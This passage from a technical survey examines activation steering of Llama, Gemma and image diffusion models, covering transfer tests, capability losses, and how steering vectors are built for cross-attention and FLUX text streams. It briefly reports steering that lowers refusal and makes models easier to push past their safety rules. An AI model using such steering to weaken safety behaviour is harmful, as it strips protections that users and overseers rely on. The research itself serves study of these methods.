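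Hao and colleagues tested vectors on questions much less like the original ones and found no clear effect. They built the vectors from multiple-choice questions and applied them to Llama 3 8B and 70B on 540 new questions, which another language model had written to resemble real requests. Llama 3 70B graded the answers for the target behaviour and for coherence. The combined score multiplies the two grades and averages over nine behaviours, so it might not reveal a vector that worked for only one of them. The researchers also had not checked the grader against human judgement. They used an optimisation algorithm to find inputs that reverse a vector's effect, but these were strange strings that a user would be unlikely to type.

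In November 2026, Raj studied the original seven behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that vectors partly transferred to questions unlike those they were built from. Sycophancy vectors built from questions about language research and tested on political questions, or the reverse, moved the answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions. Where a vector had clearly worked on its own topic, it typically had a little under half as much effect on the other. Hallucination vectors also worked in seven of eight conditions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These tests, too, only measured choices between two answers.

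Results were less consistent when the models wrote freely. Raj steered the models on 24 prompts per behaviour and had a language model grade each response from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered. For sycophancy, the average score rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For refusal, both directions lowered the score, from 2.62 without steering to 2.25 with negative steering and 2.51 with positive steering. For hallucination, both directions raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. In a few cases, Llama 3.1 did not stop writing within 4,096 tokens.

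Vectors built from multiple-choice questions therefore seem to keep more of their effect when the topic changes than when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. Multiple-choice results also poorly predict which behaviours can be steered in free text. Sycophancy was the only behaviour that positive steering failed to increase in the original 13B test, but it was the most controllable of the three in Raj's free-text results.

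### Larger models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They tested only refusal, and the effect shrank as the models grew. They summarised the trend with a curve,

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · exp(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect at any layer. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, and this one says little about other sizes.

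Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every model size. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. The original 13B scores fit this explanation. The refusal score was 0.78 without steering, and steering lowered it by up to 0.22 but raised it by only 0.08.

Hao and colleagues' results suggest that large models may just need larger steering multipliers. On questions like those used to build the vectors, positive steering helped Llama 3 8B up to a multiplier of about 2 and the 70B model up to about 6. Both reached a similar peak, so a test at one fixed multiplier would have made the 70B model look harder to steer. At the same multiplier, the larger model's writing also stayed coherent for longer.

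Neither study covers many kinds of model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found no improvement on many of them, so success on a few models does not show that steering will work on others. The 2026 evaluations also don't cover the newest systems, since Raj's four models all date from 2023 and 2024.

### Steering compared with prompting

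Users can often get the behaviour they want by asking the model for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. A language model wrote the prompt's instruction for each concept, and the steering methods learned from 144 examples per concept. Each Gemma model then had to answer ordinary requests while bringing in the concept.

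A language model graded every response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is zero if any of the three grades is zero. A response with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one that expresses the concept perfectly in broken English scores nothing. This is much stricter than the probability of an answer letter. Prompting averaged 0.894 and adding the mean difference averaged 0.239, with several forms of fine-tuning in between.

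The mean difference was better at recognising concepts than at steering, the reverse of White's smile vector. Given one passage with the concept and one without, it ranked the one with the concept higher about 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than a language model asked to rate them.

The vectors in *AxBench* were built differently from those of CAA, which may have made them less effective. Wu and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, and their negative examples answered different requests from the positive ones, so differences in topic did not cancel. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of responses to the same request, and prompting still worked much better. On Gemma 2 2B, steering with the mean difference raised the concept grade by 0.31 but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the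 concept grade by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01.

Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20 of 26, which is probably too late for the mean difference. On the same model, Wu and colleagues scored 0.297 with it at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. Even 0.297 is less than half the score for prompting in that comparison. The gap also widened when Yang and colleagues gave the model requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The mean difference introduced the concept about as often as in English, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled.

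In a test of 23 methods, some learned steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but every steering method that did so also caused more side effects on average. The learned methods also let the user adjust the strength, which is hard to do with a prompt. Methods that compute their vectors without training, as CAA does, generally had the worst balance between expressing the concept and avoiding side effects.

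In the Llama 2 tests, by contrast, the vector often beat the system prompt, perhaps because the tasks were different. Mentioning a bridge is an easy instruction to follow, whereas chat training may work against an instruction to value survival or make things up. Results also depend on how well each method is set up. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought another steering method, which had done poorly in *AxBench*, close to the level of fine-tuning, mainly by choosing and labelling its directions better.

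### The damage to other abilities

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA "minimally reduces capabilities" based on tests with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. They took ten questions per subject, reduced each to two options, and recorded the probability that the 13B model gave to the correct one. The unsteered model scored 0.63. Steering with multipliers of 1 and −1 produced scores from 0.57 to 0.65.

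Guessing between two options scores 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. In the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score by 0.06, nearly half of that margin. Because the score is a probability, the model may have become less confident without choosing more wrong answers. Most of the other changes were 0.04 or less, so the conclusion was reasonable for most of the vectors at this strength and on this test.

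Raj tested the claim more strictly by first limiting how far scores could fall on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For each model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the multiplier with the largest effect among those that stayed within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the 95 percent confidence interval. Raj then checked both the effect and the fall in scores on fresh questions.

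| Permitted loss | Combinations with any usable steering, of 56 | Passed both checks on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour on fresh questions, so nearly all the failures came from the loss of ability. Raj acknowledges that some of these failures may be statistical noise. If a harmless vector changes 5 percent of 1,500 answers, half for better and half for worse, the confidence interval extends about 1.1 points below zero, and the vector fails. At the 3-point limit, which is more informative, roughly a quarter of the vectors failed.

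The choice of test made a larger difference. With the vectors chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 problems, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions, but the average is far outside the limit. A model answers an MMLU question with one letter but writes out several steps to solve a GSM8K problem. CAA shifts every token in those steps, and an early mistake carries through to the answer. One-letter tests therefore probably miss much of the harm.

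Another sensitive measure is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In Raj's tests, steering raised it by 6.63 percent on Wikipedia articles. Hao and colleagues also found higher perplexity on almost all topics in Llama 3 8B, even at a multiplier of 1. But they measured how well the steered model predicted the unsteered model's answers, which successful steering should make less likely. Some of the increase they found is therefore the intended effect, unlike the increase on Wikipedia articles.

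Steering strength matters on nearly every measure. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the request, whichever steering method they used. In Raj's data, performance on Wikipedia text tended to worsen more when the added vector was longer relative to the residual stream (rank correlation 0.82). Weak steering can even help on some unrelated tests, where Yang and colleagues found small improvements that disappeared or turned into losses when they reversed the vector. This suggests that the vectors also contained other concepts that mattered for those tests, since general damage would not depend on the vector's sign.

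The effect also varies between models, and not simply with size. With vectors built from 89 examples and a multiplier of 2, Hao and colleagues found that MMLU scores rose by 3.7 percent in Llama 3 8B and fell by 8.4 percent in the 70B, even though the 70B's writing had stayed more coherent. Vectors built from a single example cut the scores by 31 and 60 percent, respectively. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes on MMLU and a trivia test that were typically below 5 points and at most 12.3. The same vectors also made it easier for users to get the models to break their safety rules, an effect that tests of knowledge don't detect.

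Steering also changes behaviours other than the one targeted. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the rest in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. Steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The angle between two vectors explained at most 23 percent of these effects. Raj also found only a weak correlation, 0.29, between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour. Side effects therefore need to be measured by running the model, even when two vectors are nearly at right angles.

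The damage also depends on how a method chooses which tokens to steer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B. One stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered MMLU score at every strength tested. Another lost 16 points when steering towards honesty, because it treated neutral tokens as dishonest and shifted them too.

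## What has to change to steer an image diffusion model?

The arithmetic of CAA carries over to image models unchanged. The harder part is deciding which activations to use. With a language model, the user chooses a layer, and the answer letter determines the token position. An image diffusion model has no answer letter, and it processes a grid of image patches at every denoising step. The user therefore has to choose the contrastive pairs, the kind of layer, the patches or tokens, and the steps.

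### Contrast pairs that start from the same noise

In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) made their pairs by adding a concept to a prompt. For objects, they paired each of 50 category names from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a longer version, such as "junco" (a small bird) with "junco, with Snoopy". For concepts about people, they combined 15 descriptions, such as "a girl", with 14 settings, such as "on a beach", and added the concept to the end of each of the 210 results. To replace one concept with another, they named the replacement in the second prompt, as in "a girl with an apple" and "a girl with a pear".

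The model makes an image from each prompt, and both images of a pair start from the same random noise. The noise matters because it influences the layout, the pose and whatever else the prompt leaves open. Suppose an activation were the sum of a part a(p) that depends on the prompt and a part n(z) that depends on the noise z. With the same noise in both runs, the second part cancels:

[a(p₊) + n(z)] − [a(p₋) + n(z)] = a(p₊) − a(p₋)

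If the two members of a pair used different noise, n(z₁) − n(z₂) would remain in their difference. Averaging would shrink this term slowly. If n has standard deviation σ, averaging over 50 pairs would still leave an error of about 0.2σ. Using the same noise for both members removes this error without extra computation.

In a real network the two parts interact, so the cancellation is only approximate. It works best at the first denoising step, when both runs contain the same noisy latent and only the prompts differ. After that the latents drift apart, and the difference also includes indirect effects, such as the junco moving to make room for Snoopy. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026), which steers newer diffusion transformers, uses the same noise for both runs in each pair for the same reason.

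Gaintseva and colleagues tested how many pairs they needed by computing Snoopy vectors from different numbers of pairs, three times for each number with fresh prompts and noise. The results were about the same with 50 or more pairs.

Sharing the noise does not help when the prompts differ in more than the concept. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) built an age vector from pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Making a person older with this vector also changed the person's sex, the same fault White found in the smile vector. Pairs about "a young person" and "an old person" gave a cleaner vector.

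Even when the prompts are well matched, a steering vector can carry more than the intended concept. Gaintseva and colleagues examined their vectors by replacing all of a model's cross-attention outputs with them, so that nothing else from the prompt could reach the image through those layers. The vector for "hat" produced only images of girls and women in hats. The prompt pairs had the form "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", so the girl should have cancelled out. Either the cancellation was incomplete or the model associates hats with women.

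A pair of prompts is also useless if the model cannot draw the difference between them. Ekin and Gandelsman found that their base model drew five fingers whether the prompt asked for five or six, so the pair gave them no difference to steer with.

### Building vectors for cross-attention

CASteer, the method of Gaintseva and colleagues, acts on the outputs of the cross-attention layers because the prompt's content enters the image there. For a network with N cross-attention layers and T denoising steps, the construction runs as follows:

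1. Generate an image from each prompt of a pair, starting from the same noise. At every layer i and step t, record the cross-attention output for every image patch.
2. Average each recording over the patches, which leaves one vector per prompt, layer and step.
3. Average over all the pairs, and subtract the average for the prompts without the concept from the average for the prompts with it.
4. Scale the difference to length 1.

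In symbols, with P pairs, m patches at layer i, and c₊ and c₋ for the outputs with and without the concept,

v_it = (1/P) · Σ_p (1/m) · Σ_k [ c₊(i, t, p, k) − c₋(i, t, p, k) ]

s_it = v_it / ‖v_it‖

This gives N times T vectors for each concept. Sana, a diffusion transformer with 20 cross-attention layers, would need 400 for a 20-step run. To add the concept to a new image, the program replaces each patch's output c with c + αs_it. To remove the concept, the program subtracts a multiple of the vector, which CASteer sets separately for each patch.

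Gaintseva and colleagues describe the step as L2 normalisation, which means dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, but their printed formula divides by the squared length, ‖v‖². Their argument needs the unit-length version because they later use the dot product with s to measure how much of the concept a patch contains, and that dot product equals the length of the patch's projection onto s only if s has length 1. For example, v = (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing by the length gives s = (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product with an activation of (5, 0) is 3, the correct projection. Dividing by the squared length gives s = (0.12, 0.16) and a dot product of 0.6.

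Averaging over patches discards the location of the concept. This is necessary for the vector to work on new images, where Snoopy may be somewhere else, but averaging also gives more weight to small changes spread across the background. Suppose Snoopy fills a tenth of the patches and changes them by 10 units in one direction, while the other patches change by 0.5 units in another direction. The averages over all patches are 1.0 and 0.45, so the background change is nearly half as large as Snoopy's in the vector, though it was only a twentieth as large in any one patch. CAA on language models avoids this by recording activations at a single token.

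### Which layers to steer

One reason to steer cross-attention is that when Gaintseva and colleagues steered other parts of the network, such as the self-attention layers (in which image patches exchange information), the images no longer looked like anything the model normally makes. Within cross-attention, they compared three sites by how far steering lowered the CLIP score for "Snoopy" on prompts that named the character. The score fell from 74.3 to 62.8 when they steered the keys and values (the vectors that a layer computes from the prompt's tokens before mixing them), to 48.9 when they steered the outputs of the individual attention heads, and to 48.7 when they steered the layer's final output. They label this test as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it probably used SDXL, a larger U-Net model, because they report the same 74.3 and 48.7 for SDXL elsewhere.

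They also found that steering a single cross-attention layer has almost no visible effect, whereas one layer is enough for CAA on language models. The number of layers needed depends on the concept. Steering only the last 36 layers of SDXL removed Van Gogh's style as thoroughly as steering all of them, and changed pictures in other artists' styles less, with an LPIPS of 0.12 instead of 0.19. But it removed Snoopy less completely, with a CLIP score of 57.2 instead of 48.7. The late layers seem to be enough for steering texture but not objects.

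A U-Net has other sites where one can add a vector, such as the bottleneck that Haas and colleagues used. One can also add it at the normalisation layers, which rescale activations before other layers use them. A normalisation layer rescales a vector added before it along with the activations, but a vector added afterwards reaches the next layer at full size.

### Transformers without a cross-attention layer

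FLUX.1, a family of 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformers from Black Forest Labs, has no separate cross-attention layer. In its first 19 blocks, text tokens and image patches have separate residual streams, but joint attention lets every token and patch attend to both. Later blocks process the two as one sequence. As a result, no layer's output contains only the information that image patches get from the prompt.

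Konovalova and colleagues steer the text stream in the first 19 blocks. Each block takes in a text state X, computes an update R and passes on X + R. One could add a steering vector to X + R or to R alone, which would be the closest match to steering a cross-attention output. They show with a short calculation that the two options are not equivalent.

Let X⁻ and R⁻ be the state and update for the prompt one starts from, and X⁺ and R⁺ those for the prompt one would like to imitate. Steering the update means adding R⁺ − R⁻, so the block passes on

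X⁻ + R⁻ + (R⁺ − R⁻) = X⁻ + R⁺

The wanted output is X⁺ + R⁺, so an error of X⁺ − X⁻ remains. This is the difference that was already present when the text entered the block. Steering the block's output means adding the difference between the two full sums:

(X⁻ + R⁻) + [(X⁺ + R⁺) − (X⁻ + R⁻)] = X⁺ + R⁺

and nothing is missing. With single numbers, let X⁻ = 1, X⁺ = 3, R⁻ = 0.5 and R⁺ = 1. The wanted output is 4. Steering the update gives 2, which falls short by exactly X⁺ − X⁻ = 2, and steering the output gives 4.

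The calculation is exact for one pair and one block, but SHIFT averages over pairs and steers all 19 blocks. It also scales the average to unit length, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and restores each token's activation to its original length after steering. If steering the first block already moved the text to X⁺ + R⁺, the second block would receive a corrected input, and adding its recorded difference as well would overshoot.

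In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) compute mean differences between two models. They avoid this double counting by measuring the blocks in order, with the vectors for the earlier blocks already applied. SHIFT users can offset some of the excess by choosing a lower strength.

The experiments are therefore a better reason to prefer steering the block's output. Konovalova and colleagues compared this with steering the text part of the joint attention's output. At settings that removed Snoopy about equally well (CLIP scores of 18.7 and 18.6, against 28.0 without steering), steering the block's output changed images of all five other subjects less. The FID between steered and unsteered images was 37 for dogs, compared with 56 when steering the attention output, and 40 for the cartoon character Pikachu, compared with 74. The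 attention output is only one part of the update R, so the comparison doesn't quite test the calculation, but it favours the same site.

### How a shift in the text reaches the picture

Steering the text stream can change the picture only because image patches attend to the text tokens. Meral and colleagues tested how much the effect of steering depends on this attention in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which also uses joint attention. They trained fixed vectors to make the model imitate versions of itself that other developers had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, either to render text correctly or to match human preferences. These vectors are not mean differences, but they are applied at block outputs, as SHIFT's are. When the image patches attended to the unsteered model's text keys and values instead of the steered ones, only 20.5 percent of the improvement in text rendering and 10.5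 percent of the improvement in preference scores remained.

Joint attention also lets one fixed shift of the text affect different patches differently. In cross-attention, by contrast, a patch with query q gives text token j a weight proportional to exp(q · k_j / √d), where k_j is the token's key and d is the dimension of both vectors. Adding the same vector δ to every key multiplies each term by exp(q · δ / √d). This common factor disappears when the layer scales the weights to sum to 1, so the shift has no effect. Adding the same vector ε to every value adds ε to every patch.

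In joint attention, only a share m_i of patch i's attention goes to the text, and the rest goes to other patches. Shifting the text values by ε therefore adds m_i · ε to the patch's output, so patches that attend more to the text change more. Shifting the text keys no longer cancels out, because it changes how much attention goes to the text rather than the image. Meral and colleagues treat this result as an idealised case, because real models normalise activations before attention, which makes the shifts vary between tokens.

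### One vector for each text position

CASteer averages over patches, but SHIFT keeps a separate vector for each text position. With n pairs and activations X_k at text position j in block ℓ, the vector is

v_ℓj = Δ_ℓj / ‖Δ_ℓj‖, where Δ_ℓj = (1/n) · Σ_k [ X_k⁺(ℓ, j) − X_k⁻(ℓ, j) ]

and the plus sign now marks the prompt that contains the concept. FLUX.1's text stream has 512 positions, so one concept needs 19 times 512 vectors. Konovalova and colleagues used 20 pairs for objects and 135 for nudity.

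Each vector belongs to a token position, so the fifth vector shifts the fifth token of every new prompt, whatever that token is. In a test at the attention output, these separate vectors removed Snoopy far more effectively than a single vector averaged over positions. At the same nominal strength, they lowered the CLIP score from 28.3 to 15.9, while the averaged vector lowered it to 22.8. They also changed all the other subjects more, with an FID of 143 instead of 127 for SpongeBob. Part of their advantage may therefore be that they steer more strongly, and a fair comparison would adjust the strengths until both versions removed Snoopy equally well.

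### Which denoising steps matter

Recording a separate vector for each step takes time and storage, so a single vector that worked at every step would be useful. Konovalova and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled model that makes an image in four steps. The table gives the CLIP score for "Snoopy" on prompts that ask for the character. Lower scores mean more complete removal.

| Steps steered in the transformer | CLIP score |
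|---|---|
| No steering | 28.0 |
| First two | 18.8 |
| Last two | 26.5 |
| All four, one shared vector | 18.7 |
| All four, a separate vector for each step | 18.7 |

In the table, "vector" refers to the full set of vectors for all blocks and positions. A set computed at the first step did as well as four separate sets, which the researchers call temporal invariance. But the directions do change between steps. Their cosine similarity to the first-step direction was high at the second step and lowest in the last two.

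The shared vector works because the last two steps hardly matter. SHIFT also steers a summary of the prompt from the text encoder. Steering only that summary lowers the score to 26.5, so steering the transformer in the last two steps adds almost nothing. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis of the same model by Mazur and colleagues, which found that the text stream accounted for 89.9 percent of the measured influences on the output at the first step and 5.4 percent at the fourth.

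Meral and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 40 steps. Vectors for the early half of the noise levels recovered far more of the improvement than vectors for the late half. A single set of vectors for all steps did nearly as well as separate sets for the two halves.

Reusing the first step's vectors at every step has more side effects in an older U-Net. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gaintseva and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full set of vectors for all steps. Both removed nearly all nudity. A detector counted 646 exposed body parts without steering, 10 with the first-step vectors and 7 with the full set. But when the target was Snoopy, the first-step vectors changed unrelated images more. The FID between steered and unsteered images of dogs was 50, compared with 32 for the full set. The first-step vectors are therefore a reasonable default for removing a concept, though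 the full set sometimes changes unrelated images less.

The early blocks matter most in FLUX.1 too. Steering only blocks 0 to 6 lowered the score for Snoopy to 21.7, compared with 24.9 for blocks 6 to 12 and 26.2 for blocks 12 to 18. This fits the SDXL result, in which steering the late layers alone was not enough to remove an object.

Restyling an existing photograph also requires choosing how many steps of the diffusion process to reverse. Gaintseva and colleagues first run those steps backwards, which turns the photograph partly into noise, and then denoise it while adding a style vector. Going further back gives a stronger style but loses more of the original picture. They found that at high settings the content begins to disappear because the backward run is not accurate enough.

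### Reusing vectors from another model

Vectors computed on a distilled model can also steer the model it was distilled from. For SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues compute the vectors on SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version, in a single denoising step. This gives one vector per cross-attention layer instead of one per layer per step, and they apply the same vectors at each of SDXL's 30 steps. Computing vectors from fifty pairs takes about seven minutes on one GPU. The same procedure works from Sana-Sprint to Sana. Vectors also transferred between two models not related by distillation, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5.

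Konovalova and colleagues tested whether steering vectors from FLUX.1 schnell also work on FLUX.1 dev, which they run for 28 steps. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector counted 605 exposed body parts in dev's unsteered images. Steering with dev's own vectors reduced the count to 152, and schnell's vectors reduced it to 156. The two models' nudity vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 across the 19 blocks, compared with 0.25 for vectors for two different concepts.

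The time saved is small because SHIFT records only the first step, which takes 0.57 seconds per prompt on dev and 0.55 on schnell. The result is more useful as evidence that the two models represent the concept in similar directions. Similarly, Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat version.

### Steering the text encoder

The simplest option is to leave the denoiser unchanged and shift the vectors that the text encoder produces from the prompt. Ekin and Gandelsman do this using a mean difference over only the words that express the concept. For age, they average the encoder's output vectors for "young" and for "old" over about 100 prompt pairs and take the difference between the two averages. A language model writes the pairs and picks which tokens to steer in each new prompt. If the prompt names the attribute, the language model usually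 picks that word, such as "sad" in "a sad man". Otherwise it picks the subject, such as "man" in "a man".

The choice of tokens has a large effect. In the table, edit success is the rise in an automatic score for whether the image shows the requested attribute. Image change is a learned measure of how different the image looks from the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered on FLUX.1 dev | Edit success | Image change |
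|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Tokens chosen by the language model | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All tokens | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Steering every token raises edit success slightly but changes the picture much more. In a language model, steering the last token of a prompt directly affects the next word, but an image model uses all the text vectors as context, so meaning that matters to the picture is spread over several of them.

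Ekin and Gandelsman also choose the strength automatically. Their program generates images at several strengths, compares neighbouring images with the same perceptual measure, and adjusts the strengths until the differences between them look roughly equal. It discards strengths that change the image too little or too much. This takes about 14 trial images and 26 seconds for each prompt. Because the method acts only on the text encoder, the same vectors work in other generators with that encoder, including the video model Wan 2.1.

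Gaintseva and colleagues argue that steering cross-attention outputs is more powerful in principle than steering the text vectors. For small changes, a shift Δe in the text vectors changes the cross-attention outputs by approximately GΔe, where G is a matrix of derivatives. With so many layers and patches, G is unlikely to have full rank, so there are probably changes to the outputs that no shift in the text vectors can produce. For example, a change to the text affects every patch, whereas steering the outputs directly can change just one. The best possible shift of the outputs is therefore at least as good as the best possible shift of the text vectors, if both may change the outputs by the same amount. But a mean difference may not be the best shift at either site.

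### Attributes that the prompt leaves open

Cross-attention and the text encoder are natural places to steer a concept that the prompt mentions. But "a photo of a person" doesn't say whether the person is a man or a woman, and the model still has to draw one or the other. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where such choices can be detected. They generated images from vague prompts, labelled the images with a separate classifier, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were generally more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention, especially near the middle of the U-Net.

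They argue that the prompt contains no information about the attribute, so the starting noise has to determine it. Self-attention passes information between image patches, which makes a hairstyle in one part of the picture consistent with lipstick in another.

Steering gave the same ranking. To balance the sexes, the researchers steered each batch of images towards a randomly chosen sex and measured how far the resulting proportions were from an even split. The distance was 0.564 without steering, 0.365 with steering after cross-attention and 0.085 with steering after self-attention in the same blocks, with almost identical image quality. Steering after self-attention also balanced age and race better, though image quality was somewhat lower for race. The steering vectors were the probes' weights, whereas CAA uses mean differences, so the comparison is stronger evidence for steering after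 self-attention than for CAA's way of computing the vector.

This seems to contradict Gaintseva and colleagues, whose images broke down when they steered outside cross-attention. The number of layers steered may explain the difference. Zaleska and colleagues steered only two to four self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only from step 15 onward, when the probes began to do clearly better than chance. When they steered all layers, their images also deteriorated.

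One experiment steered 100 SDXL images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes, out of 70, succeeded in 83 percent of the images, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.893. Steering 20 random layers succeeded in 51 percent (similarity 0.932), and steering all layers succeeded in 91 percent (0.779).

The result is also relevant to making contrast pairs, which usually state the concept in words. Probes could often tell whether the prompt had asked for, say, an older person or the model had drawn one unprompted, with accuracies from 57 to 89 percent on new images. But probes trained on vague prompts balanced the sexes about as well as those trained on explicit ones, and preserved slightly more of the original images (a similarity of 0.883 instead of 0.850).

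### What guidance does to the shift

Classifier-free guidance combines a prediction made with the prompt, v_c, and one made without it, v_∅, so the user has to decide whether to steer one pass or both. With guidance scale w, the rule can be rearranged:

v = v_∅ + w · (v_c − v_∅) = w · v_c + (1 − w) · v_∅

If steering changes the two predictions by Δ_c and Δ_∅, the combined prediction changes by

Δ = w · Δ_c + (1 − w) · Δ_∅

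Guidance therefore multiplies a change in the prompted pass by w and a change in the unprompted pass by 1 − w, which is negative when w is greater than 1. With w = 7, the factors are 7 and −6. If steering changes both predictions by the same amount d, the result changes by 7d − 6d = d. Steering only the prompted pass changes the result by 7d, while steering only the unprompted pass changes it by −6d, so trying to remove Snoopy from that pass alone would push the image towards Snoopy.

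The formula is exact for changes in the network's predictions, but the same steering vector may not change both predictions equally, because the two passes start from different text. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Meral and colleagues found that vectors fitted only to the prompted pass recovered more of the improvement than vectors fitted to both. When they added only the unprompted vectors from a full set, text-rendering and preference scores both fell below the original model's. Zaleska and colleagues also steer only the prompted pass.

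A steering strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the guidance scale and which passes were steered. At w = 7, the same strength can have seven times as large an effect in one implementation as in another. FLUX.1 dev avoids this issue because its developers trained the effect of guidance into the network, so it makes only one pass per step.

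## What happens to images that should have stayed the same?

These images also change, and the change grows with the steering strength. Plain CAA shifts every activation at a layer by the same amount, whether or not the image shows the concept. In the most direct test on an image model, a vector meant to blur pictures of one concept blurred unrelated pictures about as much.

### The blurring experiment

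In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) tested CAA on DMD2, a distilled U-Net model that makes an image in a single denoising step. They were interested in suppressing offensive images but did not want to print any, so they used a harmless substitute task in which the steered model should blur an image if it shows a chosen concept and otherwise leave it unchanged. The six concepts were bananas, phones, castles, apples, astronauts and elephants.

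GPT-4 wrote all the prompts. For each concept, the source set had 32 prompts that mention it, such as "A banana on a picnic blanket". The target set had the same prompts with a request for blur, such as "A heavily blurred image of a banana on a picnic blanket". All six concepts shared a control set of 32 unrelated prompts, such as "A chessboard with pieces mid-game". The steering vector is the mean activation for the target set minus the mean for the source set, so it doesn't depend on the control set. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers used the control set to train a gate that kept most of the blurring to pictures of the concept.

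They added the vector at the U-Net's normalisation layers, at strengths from 0 to 1. They then tested it on 16 new prompts that mentioned the concept and 16 that did not, such as "A golden retriever running in a park". They measured two things:

- The CLIP score between each image and the text "A blurry image". Ideally this rises for pictures of the concept and stays where it was for the others.
- The cosine similarity between the steered image and the unsteered one, after a network has turned both into vectors. Ideally this falls for pictures of the concept and stays close to 1 for the others.

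With plain CAA, the average CLIP score for "A blurry image" rose by similar amounts in both groups of pictures as the strength increased, and the similarity to the unsteered images fell equally. In the sample pictures, blur spreads over the unrelated pictures as well as the bananas at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

### Why one constant shift does not suit every image

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the first records how much of a concept a patch shows. A patch that shows the concept has the activation (3, 4), and an unrelated patch has (−0.5, 4). To remove the concept, we subtract the steering vector (2, 0) from both:

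(3, 4) − (2, 0) = (1, 4)

(−0.5, 4) − (2, 0) = (−2.5, 4)

Both patches move by two units. The first still has a third of the concept it started with. The second had nothing to remove, and its first number is now −2.5, which may be lower than anything the later layers received in training. Subtracting (3, 0) would clear the first patch completely but push the second to −3.5, so changing the strength reduces one error only by increasing the other. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, warn more generally that even a small constant shift can move activations out of the range the model encountered in training, which may harm both the steering and the quality of the output.

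This doesn't contradict the proof by Im and Li that the mean difference is the best constant shift, because their result concerns activations that all need to change. Suppose instead that a share q of the inputs needs the shift v and the rest need no shift. The best constant shift u under squared error minimizes

q · ‖u − v‖² + (1 − q) · ‖u‖²

and setting the derivative to zero gives u = qv. Half of the test images in the DMD2 experiment needed blurring, so the best compromise there is half the vector, which is too little for one group and too much for the other. If only one image in ten showed the concept, the best compromise would be a tenth of the vector, which would hardly affect anything.

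Real activations do differ in this way. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that "an angry man" and "a furious man" express different amounts of anger, and that a concept can be strong in one patch of an image and weak in another. They took the dot product of their Snoopy vector with the cross-attention outputs of SDXL at one layer in the first denoising step. The values were high for the patches that became Snoopy and low for every patch in a picture of Pikachu and a picture of a dog. A constant large enough for the Snoopy patches would therefore be far too large for the others.

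An equal shift in the activations need not produce an equal change in the picture, however. Let g be the part of the network after the steered layer, and J(a) the matrix of its derivatives at the activation a. For a small strength λ,

g(a + λv) ≈ g(a) + λ · J(a) · v

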